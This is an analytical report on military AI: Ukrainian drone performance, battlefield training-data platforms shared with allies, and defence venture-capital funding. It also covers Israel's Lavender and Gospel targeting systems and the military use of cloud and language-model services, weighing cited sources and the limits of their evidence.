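Two Altius drones crashed in US Air Force tests in November 2025. In 2026 the Altius-600M hit all its maritime targets in Taiwanese live-fire tests, according to *AI-Enabled Altius-600M Drones Demonstrate Precision in Taiwan Military Tests, Prompting Chinese Sanctions* (2026), which the OECD labels as an AI-generated summary. The drone may well have improved, but hitting every target on a test range is weak evidence of how it would perform under Russian jamming.

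The German company Helsing agreed in 2024 to supply Ukraine with 4,000 HF-1 strike drones, developed with a Ukrainian manufacturer. It later announced 6,000 of its newer HX-2 drones. In January 2026, according to Kyiv Post's summary, Bloomberg reported on a German defence ministry presentation from November 2025. According to the presentation, about 40% of the HF-1s delivered were still in Ukraine's inventory, only a quarter of the HX-2s launched successfully in one regiment's frontline tests, and both models lacked components needed for the promised AI guidance and target recognition. A ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's management had not reviewed or approved the document.

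Helsing denied that the HX-2 often failed at take-off and said it was too early to judge the drone's performance at the front, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026). Helsing (2026) said that more than six Ukrainian units wanted the drone and that the unit that had tested it had asked for over 1,000 more. It also cited hit rates at or close to 100% in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya.

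The HX-2 did much worse in combat, hitting its target in 5 of 14 cases, according to a Ukrainian document described in Militarnyi's *WELT*. The failures were mostly due to technical problems, such as unstable video, and had little to do with Russian air defences. With only 14 cases, a 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 13% to 65%. The drone's accuracy in combat could have been poor or fairly good, but it was very unlikely to match the test results.

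By the spring of 2026, at least some of the AI was working. A crew near Pokrovsk told DW that the HX-2 could find targets by itself and continue autonomously once the pilot had confirmed one (*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026). The drone could not tell whether a target had already been destroyed. While DW's reporter was there, the motor failed to start at first, and the crew later abandoned the flight because clouds made navigation difficult. On its next mission, in better weather, the crew hit a truck. The unit's senior sergeant said that the older HF-1 had also done badly at first, but Helsing had improved it after feedback and it now hit more than half of its targets in that area.

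The HF-1 and Ghost suggest that a company's ability to revise a drone can matter more than how well the first version works. They do not show that foreign drones are generally worse than Ukrainian ones. Havryliuk said that only some of the drones from more than 500 domestic manufacturers were effective enough, and KSE Institute describes cheap jammers on the Ukrainian market that failed to stop even basic FPV drones in tests. International newspapers are also less likely to report failures at a small workshop than failures at a company worth billions, and Ukraine has used large numbers of the Hornet, an American drone.

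### Many variants and little progress?

Constant revision could leave an army with hundreds of slightly different drones and few real advances. Some evidence supports this. KSE Institute describes an FPV market full of similar products, where firms face constant pressure to cut costs. It also reports that fewer than 1% of ground robots in combat were truly autonomous in early 2026, after several years of rapid development.

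Many variants are not necessarily wasteful if buyers drop the bad ones. Jammer production has become much more concentrated among leading firms, and a limited number of proven models make up most of the bomber drones in use. The state's product ranking should make other markets more concentrated too. Small improvements can also add up, as they seem to have done for terminal guidance between 2025 and the ministry's test in September 2026.

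The objection is stronger for basic research. Ukrainian developers could improve guidance software quickly partly because they started from civilian image recognition. Developers of underwater sensing had no comparable cheap, ready-made technology to start from, and their progress has been slow. Fast revision seems to be very good at adapting existing science to the front, but there is much less evidence that it produces new science. Some of its results do outlast the products. A drone version may be useful for only a few months, but developers can use its footage to train later models.

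## Who trains AI on Ukraine's battlefield data?

Most battlefield footage is of little use for teaching a model to recognise targets until someone has labelled it, marking and naming each tank or soldier in an image. Reuters reported that by late 2024 a single Ukrainian non-profit system, OCHI, had collected 2 million hours of video from drone crews. The defence ministry's main training dataset, by contrast, has 5 million labelled frames, equivalent to about 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second. Nobody would label every frame, since neighbouring ones are almost identical, but labels are clearly much scarcer than footage.

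Most of the companies that train AI on the state's labelled images are Ukrainian. More than 100 have access to one platform and more than 30 to another, and up to 12 British companies are due to join them.

An AI developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by Walrus, said in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that the quality of the data and labels mattered far more than that of the model. Brian Streem of Vermeer, however, said that a team of AI engineers given this "magical data" without a defined problem would not know what to do with it.

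### From drone video to trained model

The Avengers team, which built the ministry's dataset, began as a group of volunteers in 2022. Its method, as CSIS and the ministry describe it, has six main steps:

1. Drone crews' video reaches DELTA, which supplies most of the data.
2. People label selected frames to a common standard, which also covers details such as resolution and season. The ministry had too few staff for this, so volunteers and private teams helped.
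3. A company requests images that suit its product, for instance from drones with a similar camera and flight altitude.
4. The company trains its model inside the ministry's platform and cannot download the images.
5. Developers test models on separate images, such as a tank in different colours, in bushes or behind an anti-drone net.
6. The company installs the trained model on its drones, while the images stay on the platform.

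The test images must be separate because a model may do well on pictures it has already seen and badly on new ones. The last step works because a trained model is a set of numbers adjusted during training, so it can recognise a tank without storing videos of tanks.

### Avengers Labs and the Brave1 Dataroom

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence opened its larger dataset to Ukrainian companies in August 2026 through a platform called Avengers Labs. Companies need a licence, and the ministry rejects any that have Russian ties, are under sanctions or operate in occupied territory, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The Brave1 Dataroom opened earlier that year and concentrates on aerial targets, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*.

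| | Avengers Labs | Brave1 Dataroom |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 5 million labelled frames, mostly from DELTA | Visual and thermal images in varied weather and light |
| Targets | Tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones | Aerial targets, especially Shahed-type drones |
| Ukrainian companies | More than 30 | More than 100 |
| Developer | The ministry's DELTA team | Brave1 and partners, using Palantir software |

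The ministry's main evidence for the quality of the Avengers data is its own software's 70% detection rate. In one announcement, it applied that figure to enemy equipment visible in DELTA's video streams, and in another to "all enemy targets". The first claim is easier to believe, because the second is much broader and would include infantry and perhaps targets that no drone had filmed.

The missing false-alarm rate matters because there is so much video. The software processes more than 100,000 streams a month. *UK gets its hands on Ukraine’s Avengers AI data* (Lunden, 2026) reports that as of March 2026 it was detecting over 12,000 targets a week, or about 52,000 a month. Its detection rate could be 70% whether it raises few false alarms or many. If all 52,000 detections were real and the software also raised one false alarm for every ten streams, about 84% of its alerts would be correct.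 With one false alarm per stream, only about 34% would be correct, and analysts would spend most of their time dismissing mistakes.

The ministry probably knows the real false-positive rate, since CSIS says the separate test images help the team measure false positives. CSIS does give a rate of 1.6% for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects drones and missiles by sound.

An average of 70% could also hide large differences between a tank in an open field at noon and a camouflaged one at night. The figure describes software that analyses video for DELTA, but many companies need models that run on a drone's cheap chip, where performance may be worse. DroneXL, a drone news site, points out that no outsider has audited the ministry's numbers. RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform* reports that three products tested in Avengers Labs are now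 used successfully at the front, which is encouraging but does not show how much the data improved them.

### From Ukrainian companies to allies

By early 2025, some vetted developers could already train AI on parts of the dataset. In March 2026, Ukraine's cabinet approved a wider scheme for domestic companies and foreign partners. Fedorov, then defence minister, promised that they could train models "without direct access to sensitive databases", according to the ministry's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. In April, Ukraine announced that German partners would get data from DELTA and other systems, Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*.

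Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Avengers Labs. President Zelensky and Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, signed the agreement in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* is not legally binding and specifies no amount of money. It covers cooperation between governments, companies and universities, starting with pilot projects. The two governments also promise safeguards on data, intellectual property and exports, and can share the results with other allies if both agree.

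A month later, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, as Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. The ministry was especially interested in systems that keep working when communications fail or satellite navigation is unavailable, which Ukrainian units have also been asking for. The companies will work inside a secure system, with anonymised data that Ukraine releases after a delay.

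The first pilots involve three British start-ups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral. One project turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that protect military bases from "protestors and hostile actors", according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. The other explores low-power AI chips for drones and robots. Neither project obviously needs labelled images of Russian tanks. The government says the cable project uses Ukrainian data but doesn't specify which data. It also suggests later civilian uses at sites such as airports. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* that a defence source told Janes Britain was also considering the Avengers data for decision support and target identification, which would be a much more direct use of the platform.

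In return, Britain offers Ukraine the help of its universities, researchers and technology companies. It has also allowed the missile maker MBDA to release classified information about British components of the SCALP cruise missile, so that Ukraine can assemble the weapon locally. DroneXL presents this release as part of what Britain gave in exchange for the data. The British government announced the release and the data agreement together but did not say that one was in exchange for the other.

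### How labels shape the products

Labelled data make some products cheaper to develop than others. A company that wants to recognise Russian artillery can start training as soon as it gets access to the dataset, but it has to collect and label its own images of anything the dataset doesn't cover. Because the images come from drones that already fly at the front, the dataset has plenty of suitable examples for similar cameras but may have none for an unusual sensor.

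The ministry's published target list contains only military targets. The dataset may also include civilian vehicles, but a model trained on few of them could easily misclassify a van as a military truck. CSIS describes software from a Ukrainian company, ZIR System, that can identify civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and infantry. ZIR trained it on open-source data.

ZIR's example suggests that companies can build capable software without the state's images. Its software can lock onto targets from a kilometre away. Other companies collect their own footage by working with units at the front. The ministry says that a private company could hardly build a dataset as large and as good as its own. That is plausible, but a company may need only a small part of that data.

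It is therefore hard to tell how much the data have changed what companies build. The Dataroom opened to companies first, and Russia's nightly raids had already created a market for interceptors, so the Dataroom's larger number of companies does not show that offering images of aerial targets drew developers towards interceptors. The study of Chinese facial-recognition firms compared companies that received more data with companies that received less from similar contracts. A convincing test in Ukraine would need a similar comparison, such as between the products of companies that gained access early and those of similar companies that had to wait.

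### Would the models work in another war?

The Avengers team's first models became much less useful as the war changed. In early 2022, according to CSIS, the team trained them on video from fixed cameras along main roads to follow Russian columns. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, equipment stopped moving freely along those roads, and the team had to work with drone footage instead. This footage showed Russian vehicles from different angles, at different sizes and in different image quality.

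One model does not suit every task, even on the same front. Another National Guard developer, who goes by Jack, told Euromaidan Press that detecting a distant Shahed was a different problem from tracking a small drone 200 metres away, and that models needed different training for thermal images at night than for daylight video.

The aerial data should transfer best. A Shahed looks much the same against the sky over Kyiv as over the Persian Gulf, although hot air could change its thermal image. There is also demand for it. In March 2026 Ukraine sent anti-drone specialists to four Middle Eastern countries that had asked for help against Iranian Shaheds (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*). The ground data should be useful to Britain and other NATO members preparing for a possible war with Russia, but much less useful in a war over Taiwan, where models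 would need to recognise ships and landing craft.

Jake Steckler and Sam Winter-Levy, two AI policy researchers, are more optimistic about the value of Ukraine's data. In *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (2026), they accept that battlefield data lose value as conflicts change, but argue that American and Israeli data cannot replace Ukraine's because those data come largely from overhead surveillance and operations against weaker opponents. This seems right for a large conventional war. But by the same reasoning, Ukrainian data may be a poor substitute in a counter-insurgency campaign or a war at sea.

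A model that does not transfer directly can still be a useful starting point, since developers can retrain it with fewer new examples. The Zvook team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone. An army that copied Ukraine's labelling standards and secure platform could also adapt faster in its own war, even without using any Ukrainian images.

### Why Ukraine shares, and the risks

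Fedorov's main argument for sharing the data was that allies' work would speed up Ukraine's own autonomous systems. Hunder notes that Ukraine also wants to keep its allies' interest and funding in a long war, and Lunden mentions possible revenue.

Ukraine could lose its advantage if partners copied the data and left. The closed platform is meant to prevent this. Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that partners will keep coming back because their models need new images, and that the ministry can change or withdraw partners' access. This gives Ukraine some influence over much richer countries, but that influence would weaken if the war ended and new footage stopped arriving.

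Ukraine does not control all the footage either. Enabled Intelligence, an American data-labelling company, is offering more than half a million hours of labelled drone video from the war to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). Its chief executive did not disclose where the video came from. The video may be older or less useful than the ministry's, but it lets allied developers train models on footage of the war without Ukraine's permission.

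Footage can also reveal where a unit operates and how it fights. The delay before release reduces that danger but makes the data less current. A few weeks would hardly matter for images of tanks but could matter a lot for a new type of drone.

Anonymising the data is meant to protect soldiers who are still fighting, but it does not necessarily protect everyone in the pictures. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* describes videos of people trying to escape attacks, such as a soldier jumping or a driver swerving away from a drone. None of them agreed to have the footage used to train AI. An army that may lawfully attack enemy soldiers can hardly ask their consent to film them, so the privacy objection is stronger for civilians who happen to be in view. It is stronger still if companies later use the images for purposes unrelated to Ukraine's defence.

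A separate objection concerns what the models will do. ThreatBeat's *Ukraine to make drone videos available for training AI models* notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross opposes automated targeting without human oversight. Blurring faces or obtaining consent would not address this objection.

Ukraine also depends on a foreign supplier, Palantir, for the software underlying the Dataroom. A dispute with the company, or new American restrictions, could interrupt the work of more than 100 developers. Britain announced its own military AI partnership with Palantir in *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*, so both allies could be vulnerable to the same dispute. Avengers Labs reduces Ukraine's risk because the ministry's own team developed it. British companies, however, depend on the ministry as their only supplier, and the August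 declaration gives them no legal right to continued access.

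## Does venture capital follow military orders or lead them?

A company cannot pay its engineers with access to training data, and Ukraine's procurement agency pays for drones only after delivery. Venture capital is one way to cover costs until then. A venture fund collects money from large investors such as pension funds and buys shares in young companies, most of which it expects to disappoint. It profits at an exit, when a bigger company buys the start-up or the start-up lists its shares on a stock exchange.

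Suppose a $100 million fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies and wants $300 million back after ten years. If 15 companies fail and four return twice their stake, the last one has to return $260 million, or 52 times its stake. Venture funds therefore look for companies that could become enormous, and have little use for a firm that earns a steady, modest profit from a single customer.

### Why investors avoided defence, and what changed

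Weapons start-ups used to sell mainly to their own government, which could take a decade to place a large order and could forbid exports. Few reached an exit, and many investors also had ethical objections. In 2018, when Google employees were protesting against their company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, venture capitalists rarely invested in defence, according to Fortune (2026). Even in September 2024, an investor told S&P Global (2024) that it was "probably healthy to be skeptical" about a boom in stock market listings.

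The war in Ukraine pushed up European military budgets and showed investors that cheap drones and battlefield software worked. Jason Saltzman of CB Insights, a firm that tracks start-up funding, said mainstream funds dropped their ethical objections and began to describe defence investment as support for democratic values. The number of firms investing in defence technology rose by 41% in 2025 (Ruitenberg, 2026, *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025*).

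The war does not explain all of the growth. By CB Insights' count, funding for defence start-ups rose from $7.3 billion in 2024 to $17.9 billion in 2025, while funding for start-ups of every kind rose by 47%, largely because of AI. If defence funding had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about $10.7 billion. Some of the remaining $7 billion probably came from investors leaving other fields. In *Defense tech VC hit a record $37.9 billion last quarter* (Garfinkle, 2026), Mina Faltas, who runs an investment firm, says that AI has disrupted ordinary software companies and pushed capital into defence, robotics and space.

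### How much money there is

Totals for defence investment are almost meaningless without a definition. The data company PitchBook has published two figures for 2025, one about five times the other. The larger includes dual-use companies, whose products have both civilian and military uses, even when most of their customers are civilians. ClearanceJobs (2026) and Garfinkle give later figures using this broad definition, while Defence Online (2026) uses the narrower one. Dealroom, a European data company, counts defence start-ups in NATO countries. Ruitenberg (2026) gives its results in *European defense startups to raise record $10.5 billion in 2026, Dealroom forecasts*.

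| Count | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PitchBook, broad | $49.1 billion | $35.6 billion in the first half, then $37.9 billion in the third quarter |
| PitchBook, narrow | $9.95 billion | $12.3 billion in the first half |
| Dealroom, NATO countries | $14.5 billion | $27.1 billion by 20 September |

All three counts show rapid growth, but much of it comes from a few very large deals. By PitchBook's broad count, the number of deals barely changed between the first and third quarters of 2026, from 262 to 269, while the average deal grew from about $76 million to $141 million.

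Dealroom's figures are the most useful for comparing regions. American start-ups received 75% of the 2026 total, or about $20 billion, and European start-ups received $7.4 billion. Very large rounds made up more than 85% of the European investment. Defence start-ups now receive 11.1% of all European venture investment, according to Tech.eu's *European defencetech hits record $7.4B as investment nearly triples in 2026* (2026).

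Investment in defence AI is harder to isolate. The NATO Innovation Fund (2026) found that AI underpinned 44%, or about $3.8 billion, of the $8.7 billion that European start-ups in defence, security and resilience raised in 2025. But the $8.7 billion total is more than three times Dealroom's figure for European defence alone. In the United States, drones and autonomous systems accounted for 57% of Dealroom's 2026 total, or nearly $12 billion, but that money pays for airframes and factories as well as AI.

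According to KSE Institute, Ukrainian defence companies raised about $129 million in 2025, including grants, and most of the larger investments went to AI and software. Brave1 alone gave out more than $60 million in grants that year, so if the total includes all of them, investors provided less than $70 million.

Ukraine's output of drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment was worth $6.8 billion in the same year, more than 50 times what companies raised from investors. The army's procurement agency, individual units and thousands of charities bought most of it. Sales and investment are not directly comparable, since most sales revenue goes on parts and wages. But if companies spent 5% of their revenue on development, to take an illustrative figure, that would be $340 million, well over twice what they raised. This suggests that orders funded more of Ukraine's engineering than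 investment did.

In November 2026 UFORCE, the drone company that Honcharuk chairs, raised $700 million, more than five times what the whole Ukrainian sector raised in 2025. UFORCE is based in London, so the money may count as British in some tallies.

### Which came first?

The histories of three well-known companies differ in whether the money or the fighting came first.

| Company | Founded | First orders or combat use | Funding |
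|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | 2017 | First US government contract in 2019, drones in Ukraine early in the war | Venture-backed from its early years, $2.5 billion in June 2025 |
| Helsing | 2021 | Agreement in 2024 to supply 4,000 drones to Ukraine | €600 million in June 2025, $1.8 billion in July 2026 |
| UFORCE | January 2025 | Its naval drones had attacked Russian ships before the company existed | $700 million in November 2026 |

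Investors backed Anduril before the government did and before the war in Ukraine, and it was already a multimillion-dollar company in 2018. Its drones later struggled against Russian jamming, but its valuation doubled from $30.5 billion in June 2025 to $61 billion a year later. By then the company had many American orders, so investors were no longer betting on its technology alone.

Helsing is a mixed case. In 2024, the year of its first large agreement to supply Ukraine, it was among the three best-funded companies focused mainly on defence. But it raised its $1.8 billion round six months after press reports that its HX-2 drone had done badly in frontline tests. Investors may have believed the company's denials or expected it to fix the drone. They may also have cared more about future orders from Germany and its neighbours than about results in Ukraine.

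UFORCE's weapons were used in combat before the company raised its $700 million Series A. The company says that its Magura boats have helped destroy more than a dozen Russian warships and that its Nemesis drones have made over 300,000 combat flights (Fox and Lion, *London-based UFORCE raises $700 million Series A at $6 billion valuation*, 2026). Its valuation rose from $1 billion to $6 billion in eight months (Grosereanu, *De la 1 la 6 miliarde de dolari în opt luni*, 2026). The round included public money from Britain's state-owned National Wealth Fund, one of the two lead investors, and from a joint American-Ukrainian government fund.

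Smaller Ukrainian companies also seem to have sold to the military before attracting investors. KSE Institute describes a maker of ground robots that sells directly to a couple of dozen brigades and was already established when it raised a couple of million dollars from a foreign investor in 2025. This makes sense because a Ukrainian start-up can sell to a brigade within months, while an American one might need investors to keep it alive for years before its first big contract.

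These are all success stories, though. Companies that raised money for products no army wanted are much less likely to appear in such histories, so investors' guesses about future demand look better than they were.

### Open calls at the US Air Force

The best evidence on how orders affect investors comes from a peacetime programme in which the US Air Force gives small research contracts to small companies. In the programme's conventional competitions, the Air Force asked for something very specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also held open competitions, in which a company could propose anything it thought the Air Force might need. Anduril won its first government contract in one of these.

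*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches using companies that scored just above or just below the cutoff for an Air Force award. Three officials scored each proposal independently, and the budget determined how many of the top-ranked proposals won. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should be very similar, so a sudden jump in later success at that point is probably due to the award. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because better companies are more likely both to win contracts and to attract investors.

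In simplified form, they estimated

chance of later funding = competition effect + slope × rank + β × award

The slope captures any tendency for higher-ranked companies to do better anyway, and β is the jump at the cutoff. The main sample had 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme before. The economists followed them until early 2023.

| Later outcome | Effect of an open award | Effect of a conventional award |
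|---|---|---|
| Raises venture capital | +12 percentage points | No clear effect |
| Wins a military contract outside the programme | +11.4 points | No clear effect |
| Obtains a patent | +8.9 points | No positive effect |
| Wins more awards from small-business programmes | No clear effect | More likely |

The open awards had these effects even though they were smaller, at about $50,000 compared with $150,000 for conventional awards, so the money itself cannot be the main reason. Howell and colleagues think the awards helped because winners could show investors evidence that a very large customer was interested. Winners of conventional awards mostly became better at winning more small awards, an outcome the Pentagon did not want.

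Open competitions attracted younger companies and more companies from places like Silicon Valley, so the difference might come from the applicants rather than the rules. Controlling for company age, size and technology barely changed the results. Among 507 companies that had applied to a conventional competition before trying an open one, an open award still led to more military contracts and more original patents. The effect on venture capital was positive in this group but no longer statistically significant after the economists added their controls. Broader topics within the conventional programme also led to more patents without a clear increase in venture funding. The type of company that applies probably matters more for venture capital than for the other outcomes.

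One of the four economists, Jason Rathje, worked for the Air Force, which had an interest in the reform's success. The cutoff design leaves little room for bias in choosing which companies to compare, and others can check the code in the journal's data archive. A larger limitation for wartime is that open calls are useful when officials do not know what technology could do for them, but an army under attack often knows exactly what it needs. Ukrainian officers, for example, already knew that jamming was a problem.

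The study suggests that a small AI contract can attract a lot of private money if investors expect bigger orders to follow. Investors in this programme followed the military's interest, but the companies had chosen what to offer. Open calls are therefore likely to favour AI that already exists for civilian customers. Consistent with this, the effect on later military contracts was larger among companies outside the aerospace and defence industry.

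### What investors like and what soldiers need

In Ukraine, investors saw software as less risky than weapons. A ban on arms exports limited drone makers' growth, but software companies could avoid it. Some funds remained reluctant to finance weapons. Software can also earn high profit margins, since copies cost almost nothing. But much military AI runs inside drones that need an export licence, which reduces software's advantage over hardware. Ukraine has begun to replace the ban with controlled exports, which should make hardware companies more attractive to investors.

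A combat record also helps companies attract investors. KSE Institute advises investors to look at field tests, soldiers' feedback and mission logs, and to prefer products that meet NATO standards so that companies can export them after the war. But the head of Defence Builder, a Ukrainian accelerator and fund, warns in the same report that success in battle does not prove that a company can grow. A drone that works very well at the front may still be a poor investment if ten engineers keep adjusting it for one brigade.

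Investors and soldiers differ most clearly over ground robots. Ukrainian units are using far more of them, but European companies that make them raised only $77.6 million by September 2026, while makers of aerial drones raised $4.7 billion. Part of this gap reflects market size. Ukraine produced $6.3 billion worth of aerial drones in 2025, about 25 times its output of ground robots. Relative to output, aerial drones still attracted more than twice as much investment. This comparison is rough because the investment figures are European, the output figures are Ukrainian, and they cover different years.

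Jammers and spools of fibre-optic cable suit venture funds less well than autonomy does. Soldiers need them this month, whereas a fund must consider what armies will buy in eight or ten years. By then, better guidance software could have eliminated much of the demand for cable. Investors may therefore be right about the long run while doing little for the soldiers now at the front. KSE Institute also mentions warnings that enthusiasm for some AI applications may divert resources and that some products are overrated.

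The interests of investors and soldiers are closer in manufacturing. Soldiers want more drones, and defence investment focused on production rose from $2.6 billion in 2024 to $4.7 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook. One of its analysts expected investors' returns to depend on "execution, not invention". Money for factories increases the supply of existing capabilities but does less to create new ones.

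High prices could make investors less careful, leading them to follow one another instead of military orders or soldiers' needs. Early-stage defence start-ups have sold for 17 to 50 times their annual revenue. Even at 17 times, a company that kept a quarter of its revenue as profit and did not grow would need 68 years to earn back its price. Trae Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril, called the prices of somewhat older start-ups "completely disconnected from reality". Aidan Madigan-Curtis, a partner at the venture firm Eclipse, complained of "tourist investors" who care more about who invested last time than about what a company can do.

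Exits are still a weak point. PitchBook counted $54.4 billion worth in 2025, but more than a third came from Nvidia's purchase of Groq, whose AI chips have mostly civilian uses. Dealroom recorded 21 exits across NATO and allied countries that year, up from an average of eight in the previous four years, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Europe's $10.5B defence tech boom and the exit gap underneath it* (2026). That is still a small number for the amount invested.

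### Do investors create the demand?

An investor who has paid for 50 years of revenue in advance has a strong reason to persuade armies to buy. Faltas says that each part of the Pentagon "needs to be engaged with, and educated with, and listened to". People also move between the military and venture capital. Christopher Cavoli, NATO's former top commander in Europe, is now a partner at the venture firm Valor and joined UFORCE's board when Valor invested.

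Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, is an investor and a supplier. He backs D3, a $30 million fund whose early investments in companies such as Swarmer helped make the Ukrainian market respectable to foreigners, in KSE Institute's view. He also founded Swift Beat, now called Perennial Autonomy, which The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes as a key player in the use of AI at the front. Schmidt argues publicly that the war has brought one of the greatest military revolutions in history. He may well be right, but he has a financial interest in persuading armies of it.

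Some of these arguments have reached officials. In 2024 Doug Beck, then head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said on a podcast run by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz that the requirements process was like asking customers what they wanted and hearing "faster horses". In 2022, Congress had made every part of the Pentagon with a small-business research programme hold open competitions. Lobbying alone does not explain that decision, because congressional staff told Howell and colleagues that the Air Force programme had been the model. Investors can also tell officials about useful technology that the officials have never heard of. But an official may not be able to tell good advice from a sales pitch, especially in an army that is not fighting and so has no combat results to check it against.

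Investors' main defence is that they take risks that governments won't, because governments fear inquiries into failed purchases. Anduril had two years to develop its products before the government signed a contract. A ministry that waited until its requirements were final would have had fewer products to choose from.

This argument is strongest for young companies and much weaker for the very large rounds that now dominate funding totals, since most of those go to companies that already have customers. Governments are also taking on more of the risk. Britain has a stake in UFORCE. Its defence ministry has also partnered with the investment firm Bridgepoint to bring £500 million of private capital to growing defence companies, according to Tech.eu's *UK Ministry of Defence and Bridgepoint unlock £500M in private capital* (2026). Ukraine shares the risk through Brave1's grants. "The government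 is not just a customer here," Brave1's head of investor relations said in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Built Its Defense Tech Ecosystem on Trust, And It's Paying Off*.

A state that owns part of a supplier benefits when the supplier's products sell, which could make the state a less impartial buyer. Britain can limit the problem by keeping the people who test drones separate from those who manage its investments. Ukraine's combat results are another check, but only on products that Ukrainian units use. Most of the money in 2026 went to American companies, and many of their future customers are armies that have not fought in this war.

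## What have other wars and armies asked AI to do?

If military demand steers AI, armies with different problems should get different products. Ukraine needed cheap drones that could get through jamming. Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran could already hit most things they could identify, but they lacked the staff to find targets as fast as their aircraft could strike them, so both relied on decision-support systems. Much of that software existed before these wars, so Gaza and Iran are better evidence of how armies use AI than of how they get it built.

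### Israeli target lists in Gaza

In 2021 an Israeli officer writing as "Brigadier General Y.S." published a book calling for a machine that could produce thousands of potential targets during a war. The officer saw people as the "bottleneck". +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, identifies the author as the commander of the intelligence unit 8200.

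Demand for such a machine grew sharply after 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel. In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior militants, and only after a long check of each one. This time the army decided that every member of Hamas's military wing could be a target, whatever their rank. The list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, far too many for analysts to check in the old way.

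The army used two main systems. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings, and Lavender deals with people. As the officers describe it, Lavender works in four steps:

1. Engineers train it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
2. It searches surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people for the same characteristics, such as similar patterns of communication.
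3. It gives almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant.
4. Officers choose a threshold, and anyone rated above it becomes a suspected militant.

About two weeks into the war, the army approved wide use of Lavender because a check of several hundred names found that 90% had ties to Hamas. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people. At the error rate found in the check, about 3,700 of them would have had no such ties. One senior officer said that analysts were under constant pressure to bring more targets, and that on days without enough of them the army attacked at a lower threshold. A lower threshold lets in weaker matches than the ones the army had checked, so the real number of errors could have been higher. Another source said that the training data included civil defence workers, which would make the software more likely to mark civilians.

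Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Working 12 hours a day, 100 analysts could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names and finished in about a month. The old procedure probably took much longer than an hour per person, but the shortage of analysts evidently came partly from a decision about how much checking a junior target deserved. One officer who defended the practice said "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it".

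The Israeli military disputes most of this. In a public statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says Gospel combines datasets and suggests objects for an analyst to look into, while Lavender is a database that organises existing intelligence on militants. It says neither may be the only basis for a target. An analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised officer must approve the target, and a commander must weigh each strike's expected harm to civilians. In an earlier reply, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the military also denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

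That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, footage of which +972 Magazine obtained. The head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants and had helped find Hamas missile commanders in May 2021. The lecturer stressed that people made the final decisions. The military and its critics therefore agree that software directs analysts to particular people and buildings, but disagree about how much checking followed, which written rules cannot settle. Testimony from officers who used the system is better evidence of what happened in the early weeks, although six anonymous accounts may not be typical of the whole war.

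The war seems to have changed how the army used these tools more than how they worked. The military says it first used Gospel in an operation in 2021. The officers describe Lavender as a product of the current war, but the method described in the 2023 lecture was much the same. Both systems were built in-house, so demand reached engineers through the chain of command rather than a market.

### Cloud services and language models

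Israel turned to outside companies for computing power because the war strained the military's own servers. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press article based on internal company data, reports that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been just before the October 2023 attack. The data the military stored with Microsoft doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes. The 200-fold rise may have started from almost no use, but the growth in storage suggests that the military had come to depend on these services.

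An intelligence officer told reporters that Microsoft's cloud helped to transcribe, translate and search intercepted calls and messages, which analysts could compare with the military's own targeting systems. One officer had seen targeting mistakes caused by wrong translations from Arabic into Hebrew. According to Fortune, Microsoft later acknowledged the sales but said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. Its president, Brad Smith, afterwards told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reviewing allegations in The Guardian.

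Transcription and translation tools already had a huge civilian market, so the war increased sales without obviously changing the product. Golan Malca, a former Israeli defence research official, similarly says in The Jerusalem Post's *Ex-MAFAT official* that the war pushed civilian AI onto the battlefield quickly. He also says that the military added AI to 30% of its systems within a year of the attack. That figure could include very minor additions, and Malca now works for TSG, which sells military software.

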